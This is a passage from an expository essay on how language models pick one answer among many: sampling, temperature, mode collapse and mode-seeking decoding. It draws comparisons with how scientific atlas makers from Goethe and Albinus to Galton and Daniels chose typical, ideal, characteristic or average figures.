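# Should Language Models Depict the Typical Case or the Particular One?

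## How a language model settles on one answer among many

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how probable each possible next word is, adds one word, and repeats the process with the longer passage. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training, and most people use them by typing a request and reading one reply. One reply is often enough because there is only one right answer. But when a request has many right answers, as plenty do, the user sees only one of them.

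The prompt "Name a US state" has fifty right answers, while "Describe a patient with asthma" has millions, one for every patient. An assistant could answer the second prompt in at least four ways. It could describe the most common case, a patient with the age, symptoms and severity that doctors see most often. It could describe an ideal textbook patient, who has every classic sign of the disease and no other illness, though there may be no such person. It could present a particular case, such as a real patient from a published case report who had an unusual trigger and was misdiagnosed twice. Or it could give the range, meaning the main forms the disease takes and the share of patients who have each. All four replies could be accurate, but each would give a student who read only that one a different idea of asthma.

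Makers of scientific atlases, the reference books that show scientists what the objects they study look like, faced the same four options whenever one drawing had to represent a whole class. They argued over the choice for about three centuries. Almost every answer from a language model involves the same choice, usually unstated, and the atlas makers' arguments provide names for the options and reasons for choosing among them.

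Wong, Orlovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleStrat*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 put 87% of its probability on California when asked to "Name a US State". With the same request, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, got California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8%, Ohio 0.2%, and no other state. California does at least have the most residents. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city in the world, which is harder to defend because Valparaíso doesn't rank first by any obvious measure.

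### From scores to a single word

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary holds somewhere between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand of them. At each step, the model reads all the text so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities are positive and add up to one, and a token whose score is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

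The model still needs a rule for choosing. It could always take the token with the highest probability, which engineers call greedy decoding. More often the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, as if from an urn in which California has many more tickets than Ohio. That is sampling. A setting called temperature changes the number of tickets before the draw, by dividing all the scores by a chosen number. Suppose, to keep things small, that only three states are in the running, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

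| Temperature | California | Texas | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

A low temperature sharpens the preference and a high one flattens it, but the order of the candidates never changes.

Raising the temperature is a less effective way to add variety than the little table suggests, because a real vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens that would be nonsense at any given point. Wong and colleagues found that high temperatures reduced the skew toward California only slightly, while wrong answers began to appear. Banayeeanzade and colleagues use the underlying probabilities to explain why. In the distributions they examined, a few acceptable tokens hold most of the probability, and the other acceptable tokens are far down a long tail, mixed in with unacceptable ones. A higher temperature moves probability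 away from the most likely tokens, and much of it goes to unacceptable ones. Cutting off the tail first doesn't solve the problem, since any cutoff low enough to keep the rare acceptable tokens also lets in unacceptable ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found this problem in all 14 models they tested, and larger models did only modestly better.

An answer longer than one token is a chain of such draws, and its probability is the product of the probabilities at each step. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes a model as a tree of every text it could produce, in which each answer is one path from root to leaf. This helps show how much an answer depends on its early branches. Rios-Sialer had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, write love stories about a nurse. By default, it wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening words made the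 nurse male, same-sex couples became more frequent. But in some runs that began with a nurse "and his partner", the model continued the sentence in a way that made the nurse a woman.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, engineers show the model a very large body of text and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that the words that actually came next get higher probabilities. The result is a base model. Its probabilities estimate how often one stretch of text follows another, and they don't separately indicate whether the text is true. As Aboulalaâ (2026) writes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, "High probability therefore means typical, not correct." "Typical" here means frequent in writing, and what is frequent in writing may be rare in the world, or vice versa.

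A base model makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) shows Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output names George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and then drifts through an executive order and a plant-breeding treaty to a note on what day of the week 2009 began. It reads much like a web page. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later stages of training, responds to the same prompt with two sentences about Bush and the dates of his presidency.

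Those later stages are together called post-training, and Lambert divides them into three. The first is fine-tuning on examples. The model still predicts the next token, but the text now consists of requests followed by good answers, so it learns to answer instead of rambling. The second is preference training, in which people or other models compare whole answers to the same request and mark which is better. Engineers commonly use these comparisons to build a second model that scores answers, then adjust the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more probable. They do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts toward what scored well. The third stage applies reinforcement learning to tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known solutions, so the score doesn't depend on human taste.

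These stages improve the model's answer to a request with one right answer, but when a request has fifty, such as naming a US state, each stage changes what the probabilities reflect. After fine-tuning they reflect what the writers of the examples wrote, and after preference training they reflect what raters liked. A rater who compares two answers judges each as a single answer, so the comparison contains no information about whether the model would give a good spread if fifty people asked. This training reduces variety, and the state names suggest that the model's choice depends on more than word frequency. As a stand-in for training data, Zhang and colleagues counted state names in RedPajama, a public collection of text. New York came first and California second, probably because New York is also the name of a city. A model that simply echoed such text would say New York quite often, but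 the model they tested never did when given the plain request.

### The most probable answer can be a strange one

A distribution is the set of possible cases together with how often each occurs. It can be summarized as a single value in several ways. Suppose seven patients at a clinic wait 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 125 minutes. The mean is the total divided by seven, which is 30 minutes. The median is the middle value when the waits are in order, which is 15 minutes. The mode is the most common value, which is 5 minutes. If the clinic advertised a typical wait of 5 minutes, it would be reporting the mode accurately, but five of the seven patients would have waited longer.

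State names have no mean, because they can't be added together, and no median, because they have no natural order. The same is true of stories and descriptions of patients. For text, then, the mode is usually the only one of the three available, and it can easily mislead.

*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) works through a standard example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and is tossed 100 times. The most probable number of heads is 60, and there is about a 97% chance of getting between 50 and 70. But the most probable sequence is heads every time. Replacing one tail with a head multiplies a sequence's probability by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Turning a sequence with 60 heads into all heads takes 40 replacements, which makes all heads about 11 million (1.5⁴⁰) times likelier than any one sequence with 60 heads. All heads would still turn up only once in some 15 sextillion attempts (15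 followed by 21 zeros). There are more than 10,000 trillion trillion sequences with exactly 60 heads, and together they account for about 8% of attempts.

People group sequences of coin flips by their number of heads, but the probability of a particular sequence doesn't depend on that grouping. "Most probable" therefore has no meaning until we define what counts as one outcome.

Information theorists use the term "typical set" for the sequences that a random process tends to produce. Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A sequence of tosses belongs to the set if its surprise per toss is close to the coin's average, which is 0.97 bits. A run of pure heads has only 0.74 bits per toss, so it is too predictable to be typical. As sequences get longer, the set comes to hold nearly all of the probability. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) applies this idea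 to text.

A long text is more like the hundred tosses than the one-word reply. If a model's most probable token has a 90% probability at every step, the model will choose it at all 200 steps of a 200-token answer about once in 1.4 billion attempts. Two people who make the same request at ordinary settings will therefore almost never get the same long answer word for word. Their answers can still be alike in broader ways, just as different runs of a hundred tosses have similar numbers of heads. Three example stories about a bear in Zhang and colleagues' paper differ in wording, yet each begins with an old bear ambling through a forest or a morning mist, and in two of them he has walked the same path for fifteen years. Banayeeanzade and colleagues mention a collection of GPT-4 stories of which 59% open with "Once upon a time". The most probable answer to "Name a US state" is also the usual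 one, but hardly any user will ever see the single most probable story, even though nearly everyone may get the most probable kind of story.

Some years before chat assistants existed, machine translation researchers found that the mode, a model's most probable output, could be a bad translation. Translation programs looked for the mode with a shortcut called beam search, which keeps a few promising partial sentences and drops the rest. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a slow search that was guaranteed to find the mode and ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was empty. The exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while beam search scored 30.3. The programs had worked because beam search was failing to find the most probable translation.

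Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the models' bias toward short output. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the search for the mode. They drew 1,000 random translations per sentence. For most sentences the empty translation never came up, and for the rest it came up about once. The random draws matched human translations fairly well in length and choice of words, and better than the beam search results did. Eikema and Aziz called the mode "essentially arbitrary" because it held so little of the probability. Both accounts have some merit. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) reports that changes in training sharply reduced the number of empty translations, in one case nearly to zero, so the empty translation was a fault that engineers could repair. But like the coin, which has no fault, a better-trained model will still have a mode that almost never occurs.

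In the same experiments, single random translations scored below beam search on average, so a random draw isn't necessarily the best reply. A compromise did well, which was to draw 30 translations and keep the one that most resembles the other 29. It slightly beat beam search overall on sentences like those in the training data. This method picks an actual draw because it represents the rest, which differs from picking the mode or taking an average.

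### Three questions about one request

Discussions of variety in language models tend to run three questions together.

A single answer may show the most common case, an ideal, a particular case or the range of cases. To find out which, we have to compare the answer with the world. If an assistant describes an eight-year-old with asthma, we can learn only from patient records whether most asthma patients are like that, not by asking the assistant a thousand more times.

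Another question is how much the answers vary when many people make the same request, or one person repeats it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures this variation by the chance that two independent answers match. By that measure, the 95% share for California means that two answers match about 90% of the time, compared with 2% if a model drew evenly from the fifty states. Whether 90% is too high depends on what the answers are supposed to match, and the paper uses human answers as its standard. On survey questions, three of the four models tested, before any further training, gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as human respondents did. On programming problems, where the paper scored similarity instead of exact agreement, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than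 people did. These models are small, so the result is weak evidence about the largest ones, but it shows that too little variety is not inevitable.

Zhang and colleagues asked the model for several states with a probability for each, instead of one state. The probabilities it gave, averaged over ten trials, came close to the frequencies in the RedPajama text. So a model may give nearly everyone the same state and still describe the alternatives fairly well when asked.

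A model can do well on any one of these and badly on the others. If a model asked to name a state chose evenly among the fifty, its answers would vary as much as possible, but a person who asked once might see "Delaware" and learn nothing about the other forty-nine. A reply that listed the forms of asthma with their frequencies could be identical every time and be just as informative. A model might also describe a different asthma patient to each of a hundred students but make every patient a textbook case. Researchers who count repeated answers would find plenty of variety, but no student would have read about an atypical patient, such as one who had been misdiagnosed twice.

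## How atlas makers drew one picture to stand for a class

An anatomist who wants to publish a picture of the human skeleton has to pick a skeleton, and no two are alike. In *The Image of Objectivity*, the historians of science Daston and Galison (1992) studied how makers of scientific atlases dealt with this problem from the late seventeenth century to the twentieth. In their account, an atlas standardizes the objects a science studies. Students learn from its plates what a healthy liver looks like, and scientists in different cities can compare their specimens with the same picture. Raw specimens can't serve this purpose because each has its own quirks. Every science therefore needs what Daston and Galison call "working objects", which are stand-ins for things too numerous and varied to manage.

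An atlas maker who copies accurately must still choose which object to copy. For his 1733 atlas of bones, the English anatomist William Cheselden had two artists use a camera obscura, a device that projects a scene onto a surface for tracing. The tracing needed little judgment, but Cheselden still chose the skeletons and posed them, in one case setting a cat with an arched back against a growling dog.

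Until about the middle of the nineteenth century, atlas makers were proud of such decisions. They aimed at what Daston and Galison call truth to nature. A picture should show what a kind of thing really is beneath the accidents of single specimens, and only someone with long experience could see this. Their successors came to distrust that kind of judgment, but the earlier makers thought it was what made an atlas worth buying. The earlier makers disagreed about where to find the truth of a class, and Daston and Galison sort their answers into typical, ideal, characteristic and average. Each meant a different way of working and gave the reader a different picture, though the words sound nearly interchangeable.

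### An archetype that matches no animal

In the 1790s the German poet Johann Wolfgang von Goethe, who also studied anatomy and botany, proposed an archetype of the animal skeleton, a general picture that would contain the forms of all animals "as potential" and guide an orderly description of each one. He rejected using a familiar animal as the standard for describing the others because "the particular can never serve as a pattern for the whole."

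Goethe worked from a long series of observations. He thought a single observation unreliable because so much in it depends on the observer's mood, the light, the weather and the handling of the object. Someone who had examined many specimens could set aside what varied and keep the arrangement that persisted. For example, a human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper each have one long bone nearest the body and two beyond it. A diagram of that arrangement fits all three limbs without depicting any one in particular. Goethe also sketched an *Urpflanze*, or original plant, from which he could derive the higher plants in thought, though it depicted no particular plant.

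The "typical" animal in Goethe's sense is an archetype, something like a plan from which one could construct the members of the class. It is neither the most common animal nor the average one, so nobody could compute it by counting. A naturalist who knows the plan can tell which bone in the flipper corresponds to which bone in the arm, but the plan is of little use to someone who only wants to know what a bat looks like.

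Daston and Galison point out that Goethe distilled the type from many observations to protect himself against the accidents of any one of them, though modern readers may suspect that he was letting his imagination into the science. He was partly right, since a series does cancel out the effects of bad light or a damaged specimen. But one experienced person still had to get from the series to the archetype in his own mind, and another naturalist with the same bones might have arrived at a different plan. Goethe said that he tested his archetype against observation, but the test was loose because no animal was supposed to match the archetype, so a mismatch couldn't refute it.

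### The skeleton that Albinus mended

Bernhard Siegfried Albinus, professor of anatomy at Leiden in the Netherlands, published his atlas of the skeleton and muscles in 1747. He wanted readers to see a body they could take for a real one. He and his artist and engraver, Jan Wandelaar, spent more than eight years on its 40 plates, according to the Claude Moore Health Sciences Library's *Bernhard Siegfried Albinus (1697-1770)*.

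Albinus began by choosing a specimen. Hendriksen (2012), in *Aesthesis in anatomy*, quotes his criteria from the preface. The skeleton had to be adult, male, "of a middle stature", well proportioned and free of deformity, with signs of both strength and agility, and every part of it had to be "beautiful and pleasing to the eye". Middle stature is close to an average, but Albinus judged most of the other criteria by eye.

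The skeleton was then copied with great care. Albinus left the ligaments and cartilage on the bones so the skeleton would hang naturally, and he held it up with a tripod and cords that ran through the spine and limbs to the walls and ceiling. To check the pose, he found a thin man of the same size, stood him naked beside the skeleton and compared the two. It was winter, and the man insisted on a fire, which made the skeleton rot faster. The drawing took about three months. Albinus moistened the joints with water when they dried out, sprinkled the skeleton with vinegar when it began to decay, and wrapped it at night in paper and cloths soaked in vinegar.

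Albinus also worried about perspective. An artist who stands close to a skeleton sees the chest straight on but the skull and feet at a slant, and so draws them out of proportion. Standing farther away reduces the distortion but makes the details hard to see. His colleague, the physicist Willem 's Gravesande, suggested using two grids, as Ambrosio (2015) describes in *Objectivity and Representative Practices across Artistic and Scientific Visualisation*. Wandelaar first stood 40 Rhenish feet (about 12.5 metres) away and looked through a grid of 7.3-centimetre squares set in front of the skeleton. He drew only the general layout, square by square, on paper with matching lines. At that distance, the top and bottom of a 1.7-metre skeleton lie only about 4 degrees from the centre of view, compared with about 34 degrees from 4 feet away. For the details he used a finer grid, with squares a tenth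 as wide, which Albinus set 4 feet from the skeleton and lined up with the larger one. Historians disagree about exactly how Wandelaar used the finer grid, but its purpose was to let him add detail without the distortions of a close view.

The finished plates show a corrected version of that skeleton. Albinus found it "not altogether so perfect" as he wished, so he had the less perfect parts "mended in the figure", just as portrait painters leave out a blemish on a handsome face. An anatomist can correct everything in a drawing, including faults he could not repair in the real skeleton. Albinus thought he could "express the perfection of nature" this way, or come very near it.

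Albinus saw no conflict between measuring the skeleton so carefully and mending its defects in the drawing. The grids and the thin man kept Wandelaar from introducing errors of his own, while the mending made the picture show the perfect skeleton. In Daston and Galison's reading, Albinus believed that the perfect skeleton was as real as any particular one, although perhaps no body contained it. The way to learn about it was to study one specimen painstakingly, but a faithful drawing of that specimen would not have shown it. On those premises, leaving a defect in would have made the picture inaccurate. Anyone who thinks that only particular skeletons exist will object that Albinus published a picture of something other than the skeleton he measured.

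Ludwig Choulant, a nineteenth-century historian of anatomical illustration, defended the practice on different grounds. He wrote that an artist without an anatomist's guidance produces "a purely individual and partly arbitrary representation", whereas the expert's corrected figure sums up "countless peculiarities" that the expert has seen. This is a good argument about who should draw the standard, since no one can tell a quirk from a normal feature without having seen many bodies. But the reader sees only the summary and doesn't learn how skeletons differ, which the anatomist had to know to make the picture.

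A reader also can't tell which bones were copied and which were corrected. Hendriksen reports that guides at a museum in Leiden have suggested that the arms in the plates are too long and may be a chimpanzee's. She finds this unlikely, and thinks that distortion in the drawing process or Albinus's own ideas about proportion would better explain the length. The original skeleton might settle the question, but it has disappeared, and Albinus didn't record what became of it. Two of his plates show an ideal figure, not an actual man, in front of Clara, a real rhinoceros who came to Leiden in 1741.

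Albinus seems to have taken for granted that the perfect human being was a man. One of the faults he avoided was "a juvenile or feminine roundness and slenderness", so he treated women's skeletons as falling short of the standard. The German anatomist Samuel Thomas von Soemmerring later constructed an ideal female skeleton, which Daston and Galison call "ideology-laden". Albinus's preparations of fetal and infant skeletons were famous, but he held that bones reached perfection only after about thirty years and then declined. An anatomist who chooses a single perfect body assumes that men and women, children and adults, are better and worse versions of one thing. If they are different forms, each needs its own picture, and the anatomist can't use a sense of beauty to decide how many pictures to make.

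Idealized pictures are still used, for good reason, where the reader needs to recognize something. American Scientist (2008), reviewing Daston and Galison's later book on objectivity, notes that field guides to birds and plants still show a composite, an ideal member of each species. A birdwatcher needs to see the marks that separate one species from another, and one bird's missing feather doesn't help with that. Such a picture misleads when someone takes it as evidence of what most members look like, or as a standard for what they ought to look like. The second mistake is easy to make with a figure like Albinus's, since he chose it partly for how it ought to look.

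### Real bodies as representatives

The London anatomist William Hunter made the opposite choice. His atlas of the pregnant womb (1774) consists of what he called simple portraits, in which the artist drew the object as he saw it. Suitable bodies were scarce. According to UNSW Embryology's *William Hunter 1774 plate 11*, Hunter wrote in his preface that many of the drawings were prepared in 1751, 23 years before publication. He used thirteen subjects at various stages of pregnancy. One plate shows the womb of a woman who died suddenly in her ninth month.

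Hunter admitted that a portrait of one subject "will often be somewhat indistinct or defective in some parts." He also granted that a figure assembled from several bodies can show in one view what no single body shows, with better arrangement and greater precision. He preferred the portrait anyway, because it carried "the mark of truth" and because he admired the elegance of the natural object. Albinus might have accepted Hunter's whole comparison and still have rejected the portrait.

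"As he saw it" also needs some qualification. Anatomists of the time injected bodies with wax or dye to keep the vessels open, as did Hunter. He said he had not moved so much as a joint of a finger, yet he injected spirits into one womb to raise it, as nearly as he could guess, to the shape it had when he first opened the abdomen. The drawing is faithful to the womb as it lay on the table, but its shape there depended partly on Hunter's guess.

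Hunter meant each plate to show what pregnancy looks like in general, not just to record one of his thirteen subjects. Daston and Galison call a picture "characteristic" when it depicts one real member of a class and the maker offers it as representative of the rest. The reader gains a great deal when the maker draws a real object instead of an ideal, because its parts occurred together in one body and a second observer could in principle have checked the drawing against it. But the reader can't tell from the plate whether the maker chose a representative example. Hunter's thirteen subjects were spread over nine months of pregnancy, which left few bodies for any one stage. They had also died while pregnant, so a feature common among them might have been related to their deaths.

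Atlas makers found it hard to depict disease without drawing real individuals. People have some notion of perfect health, so an ideal skeleton makes sense, but it is hard to say what a perfect diseased liver would be. Between 1829 and 1835 the French pathologist Jean Cruveilhier published an atlas of diseased organs, with colored plates and a detailed history of each case. He identified one subject as Esther Benoit, a 25-year-old laundress. Cruveilhier gave practical reasons for drawing such cases at once. A student of normal anatomy who misses something can look at the same organ a twentieth time, whereas for a pathologist "a lost occasion may perhaps never recur." Preserving the organ in alcohol changes its form and color, and only a few people will ever see the specimen.

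Cruveilhier used his cases to argue about diseases in general. In one discussion he conjectured that an inflammation of the lymphatic vessels had come first and caused the inflammation of the membrane that lines a joint. Daston and Galison observe that such a claim makes sense only if the patient represents everyone with the ailment. But the rarity that made the drawing worth publishing also made it hard to know whether the patient was representative, because judging that requires having seen other cases. An anatomist who has handled a hundred healthy thighbones can say whether one is typical, but a pathologist with two examples of a disease has little basis for the same judgment.

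For those who believed in fixed types, a single case was enough to represent a class. B. A. Morel, in an 1857 French treatise on what he called the degenerations of the human species, held that constant causes produce diseased types as fixed as healthy ones. He pictured two girls whom he judged so alike in body and mind that one description would do for both. Biologists formally adopted a more modest version of the practice with the type specimen, a preserved individual that stands for its whole species. A type is supposed to have all the main characteristics of its group, but it was usually, Daston and Galison note, the first specimen found, which is no evidence that it was representative.

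### Averaging without an artist

Measurement gave atlas makers a way to choose a standard without judging by eye. Gottlieb Gluge, professor of anatomy in Brussels, was a follower of the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet. In an atlas of diseased tissue (English edition, 1853), he attacked the habit of estimating sizes by looking. He weighed organs to the hundredth of a gram and recorded whose they were, as in "Male. Baker. Suicide". The weights showed how much even normal organs differ. Gluge still took the average as a sign of an underlying type, and he held that bodies could vary from it only within strict limits.

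Daston and Galison call Quetelet's version of this view statistical essentialism, the belief that a real type lies behind the varied individuals and that averages reveal it. An average alone can't show that such a type exists, because any set of numbers has one. You could average the pooled weights of hearts and livers, but the result wouldn't describe any organ. Someone has to decide beforehand that the things weighed belong together.

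The English scientist Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, set out to average faces. The idea came from a prison inspector, Sir Edmund Du Cane, who asked him to examine photographs of criminals and define the facial types that went with different kinds of crime, "if there be any", as Galton recalled in *Memories of my life* (1909). Galton wanted a machine to do the abstracting because he thought that particular faces bias artists' imagination and that no two artists agree on a typical form.

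Galton explained how to make a composite portrait in *Composite Portraits, Made by Combining Those of Many Different Persons*, a paper he read in London in 1878. He took photographs of similar size and pose, made two pinholes in each, and hung them on a pair of pins like a pack of cards, so that all the eyes fell in the same place. He then exposed a single photographic plate to each portrait in turn. If copying one portrait took 80 seconds and the pack held eight, each got 10 seconds. Lines that many of the faces shared came out dark, and individual peculiarities left little or no trace. The outline was a band instead of a fine line, and its width roughly showed how much the faces differed, which an average does not show.

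Galton's composite portraits of men convicted of murder, manslaughter or violent robbery looked rather handsome. The "special villainous irregularities" had disappeared, he wrote, and what remained was the man who is liable to fall into crime. He added that all composites are better looking than the faces that go into them, since averaging the exposures removes the blemishes of each. A procedure designed to find the average had therefore produced something like Albinus's ideal.

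In the discussion after the paper, Du Cane said that if some feature did distinguish a class of criminals, it should come out in a clear line. Hyde Clarke objected that the process had eliminated the criminal characteristics. He said that an average was artificial, and that Galton had produced one instead of a distinctive type. Clarke seems to have had the stronger argument. If the irregularities vanish when the faces are laid over each other, the men were irregular in different ways, which is evidence against a single criminal face. A composite of law-abiding men, made in the same way, would have been the most useful comparison. Galton proposed making composites from several batches of portraits and checking whether they agreed. Agreement would show that the average was stable, but not that it represented a distinct type.

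The camera replaced the artist's drawing, but people still had to make other choices. Courts had decided who counted as a criminal, and Galton decided which crimes to group and which features to line up. For family portraits, he proposed giving each parent four times the exposure of a grandparent, aunt or uncle. These choices were at least explicit, and someone else could repeat the work with different weights, which nobody could do with Goethe's intuition.

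The only artist involved was a wood engraver, whom Galton needed to copy a composite of three men for printing. Galton judged that the photograph resembled all three equally, but the engraving came out exactly like one of them, a man whose portrait the engraver had never seen. Galton took this as proof that the composite was a true combination. It also suggests that people find it hard to look at an average without seeing an individual in it.

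Ten years later, Galton conceded a technical fault. He wrote in *Composite portraiture*, an 1888 letter to a photographic journal, that a composite is an aggregate of its components and not their mean. The mean of a narrow face and a wide one would have a single jawline halfway between the two, but their composite has two faint jawlines, which Galton called ghosts. He suggested stretching every portrait to the group's average proportions and straightening the lopsided faces before combining them. This would have removed much of the blur, and with it most of the evidence that the faces had differed.

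### Nobody was average in ten ways at once

Galton thought his composites had "a surprising air of reality", and said that nobody who glanced at one would doubt that it showed a living person. Gilbert Daniels, a lieutenant at the US Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio, used measurements of a large group of men to test whether living people come close to the average in every respect at once. He wrote *The "Average Man"?* (1952) for engineers who designed clothing and equipment around average dimensions.

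His data came from a 1950 survey of 4,063 flying personnel. From more than 130 measurements he picked ten useful for making clothes. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he fell within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. (The standard deviation measures how far the members of a group typically lie from its mean.) Daniels admitted that any such definition is arbitrary. His range covered roughly the middle 25 to 30% of the men on most measurements, and it was usually at least as wide as a full clothing size. He rounded the limits to whole centimetres, which usually widened the range slightly. For neck size, where a centimetre matters more, the rounded range included 42% of the men.

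He then applied the ten measurements one after another, each time keeping only the men who were still average. The last column of the table below, calculated from his counts, shows how many men would have remained if the measurements had been unrelated.

| Measurement | Average on this one | Still average on all so far | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
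| Chest | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Trunk circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hips | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist | 990 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

Bodily measurements are somewhat correlated. A man of average height is more likely than others to have an average sleeve length, which is why 28 men passed the first five tests when only about six would have if the measurements were unrelated. But the correlation was far too weak for anyone to pass all ten. Daniels also looked at 100 measurements of one of the two men who had passed the first nine tests. On 38 of them, the man fell outside even the middle 40% of the group.

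The result is partly built into the method. With enough measurements and a narrow enough band, no one in a varied population will be average on all of them. But anyone who draws a complete average man also has to make him average on every measurement at once, because the drawing must give him a height, a chest size, a neck size and so on.

Hardly any of the men are close to the average on all ten measurements at once, just as the most probable sequence of 100 tosses of the coin almost never comes up. To find a man's overall distance from the average, we can express each of his ten gaps from the mean in standard deviations, add their squares, and take the square root. By the definition of the standard deviation, each squared gap averages 1 over the whole group, so the sum of the ten averages 10, however closely the measurements are related. The root-mean-square distance from the all-average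 man is therefore about 3.2 standard deviations, while someone who only just passed all ten tests at Daniels's 0.3 limit would be less than 1 away.

The ten averages are still correct. Guessing the mean chest size for an unknown airman gives the smallest squared error over many guesses, and the same is true of the other nine measurements. Daniels's finding applies when someone reads the ten averages together as a description of one person. The same problem can arise with diseases. If each of ten classic signs of a disease appeared in 70% of patients, and the signs were unrelated, fewer than 3% of patients would have all ten. A textbook patient with every sign would therefore be rare, even though each sign is common.

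Even for a single dimension, the average can be the wrong number to use. In Daniels's example, a doorway cut to the average man's height makes about half the men stoop, while one cut for a man of 6 feet 1 inch lets 95% of them through upright. For problems with one dimension, he told engineers to use the range and referred them to an upcoming report on 131 measurements. He had no general table for problems with several dimensions, because the possible combinations were nearly infinite. He told engineers with such problems to telephone the Anthropology Section and explain what they were building.

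## How atlas makers turned to individual specimens and then to ranges

Daniels could test the idea of an average man against thousands of real ones, but a botanist of the 1860s who wondered whether a picture showed a typical orchid had little to go on except another botanist's opinion. Walter Fitch, who illustrated many of the plant books of Victorian Britain, thought this gave the experts too much power. Daston and Galison quote an 1869 article in which he warned would-be botanical artists against drawing orchids too accurately, because some species vary so much that experts might accuse an artist of error for copying a specimen correctly. Fitch joked that artists should leave abnormal growths alone, since one might "destroy a pet genus" or upset a specialist's favorite theory.

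Fitch still believed that an artist needed to know the normal structure of orchids. But he complained that an expert who decides what is typical can also dismiss specimens that don't fit, and then no picture can show that the expert is wrong. In 1851 his patrons, the botanists William and Joseph Hooker, had distinguished "characteristic" from "faithful" figures of a rhododendron and recommended both. By the 1870s many scientists trusted only the faithful kind. Earlier paleontologists had drawn broken fossils as if they were whole, but their successors took pride in printing specimens with the damage showing.

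Daston and Galison point out that scientists were turning against ideal figures before photographs became common in medical atlases, so photography suited an existing worry about such figures rather than creating it.

### Keeping judgment out of the picture

Daston and Galison call the new ideal mechanical objectivity. Atlas makers who held it tried to produce pictures by a fixed routine, with a machine where possible, so that nobody's taste, theories or sense of the typical could alter them. Scientists held their artists to this ideal first and later themselves, and many described interpretation as a temptation they had a duty to resist. The French physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey, whose instruments recorded a pulse or a breath as a curve, predicted in 1878 that such curves would replace words wherever scientists studied movement or change.

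A picture is "objective" in this sense if no one has adjusted it, even if it is inaccurate. A painter could match the colors of a fresh organ better than any camera of the time, so atlas makers who chose the camera accepted a worse likeness to avoid such adjustments.

Johannes Sobotta, a leading German anatomist, wanted such pictures but also wanted students to learn from them. He refused woodcuts for his anatomy atlas because they left too much to the engraver's discretion. Galton's engraver, for example, had turned a composite of three men into a likeness of one. For a 1902 atlas of tissues under the microscope, Sobotta took most of his samples from two hanged men, whose bodies he said were still warm two and a half hours after death. A draughtsman then worked from photographs of the samples. But Sobotta didn't want too much precision, because every accidental flaw in a sample would then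 end up in the drawing. For some figures he therefore used two or three samples, cut up the enlarged photographs, pieced the parts into a mosaic and judged the drawing against that. He wrote that this gave the draughtsman no opportunity for subjective alterations.

Sobotta decided which features were accidents, which samples to combine and where to cut. The resulting mosaic matched no single piece of tissue, just as Albinus's mended skeleton matched no single skeleton. Albinus, however, told his readers that his figure showed the perfection of nature. Sobotta described his procedure but left open whether the result was an ideal, a typical case or something else, so his readers could know every step he took and still not know what the picture represented.

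Erwin Christeller went further in his 1927 atlas of healthy and diseased organs. He advised scientists to send their specimens to the publisher instead of drawing figures themselves, so that technicians could reproduce the specimens by purely mechanical means. Some of his thin slices of tissue had frayed at the edges or lost their soft parts, and he printed them that way. One plate shows a tumor at the outlet of the stomach, with a ragged fringe of fibers. He removed dust and crack lines but made no other corrections, because he felt obliged to show the limits of the technique.

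Christeller left in the torn edges, which are ugly and irrelevant, so he probably didn't tidy up the tumor either. But the edges are evidence only about what happened after he had picked that slice of that tumor, and they can't show a student whether other such tumors look the same. Christeller also supervised the photographers and color engravers throughout, and lent them his own instruments. He granted that drawings had many advantages but considered photographs far superior as proof. That seems right, since his plate is good evidence that one tumor looked like this, and an ideal figure couldn't give a reader that evidence.

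### X-rays in court

Within a few years of the discovery of X-rays in 1895, American surgeons feared that patients would use the pictures in malpractice suits, for example to prove that a bone had been badly set. No artist had touched the pictures, and they showed what the eye could not see. The surgeons expected lawyers to call them infallible and juries to believe it.

An X-ray picture is a shadow cast by rays that spread out from a tube, pass through the body and fall on a plate. Its shape depends on the positions of the tube, the body and the plate. If the tube is 50 centimetres from the plate, a bone 10 centimetres above the plate casts a shadow 25% too large, while a bone on the plate appears at its true size. Moving the tube sideways shifts the shadows of higher parts more than those of lower ones, so two aligned pieces of bone can appear displaced.

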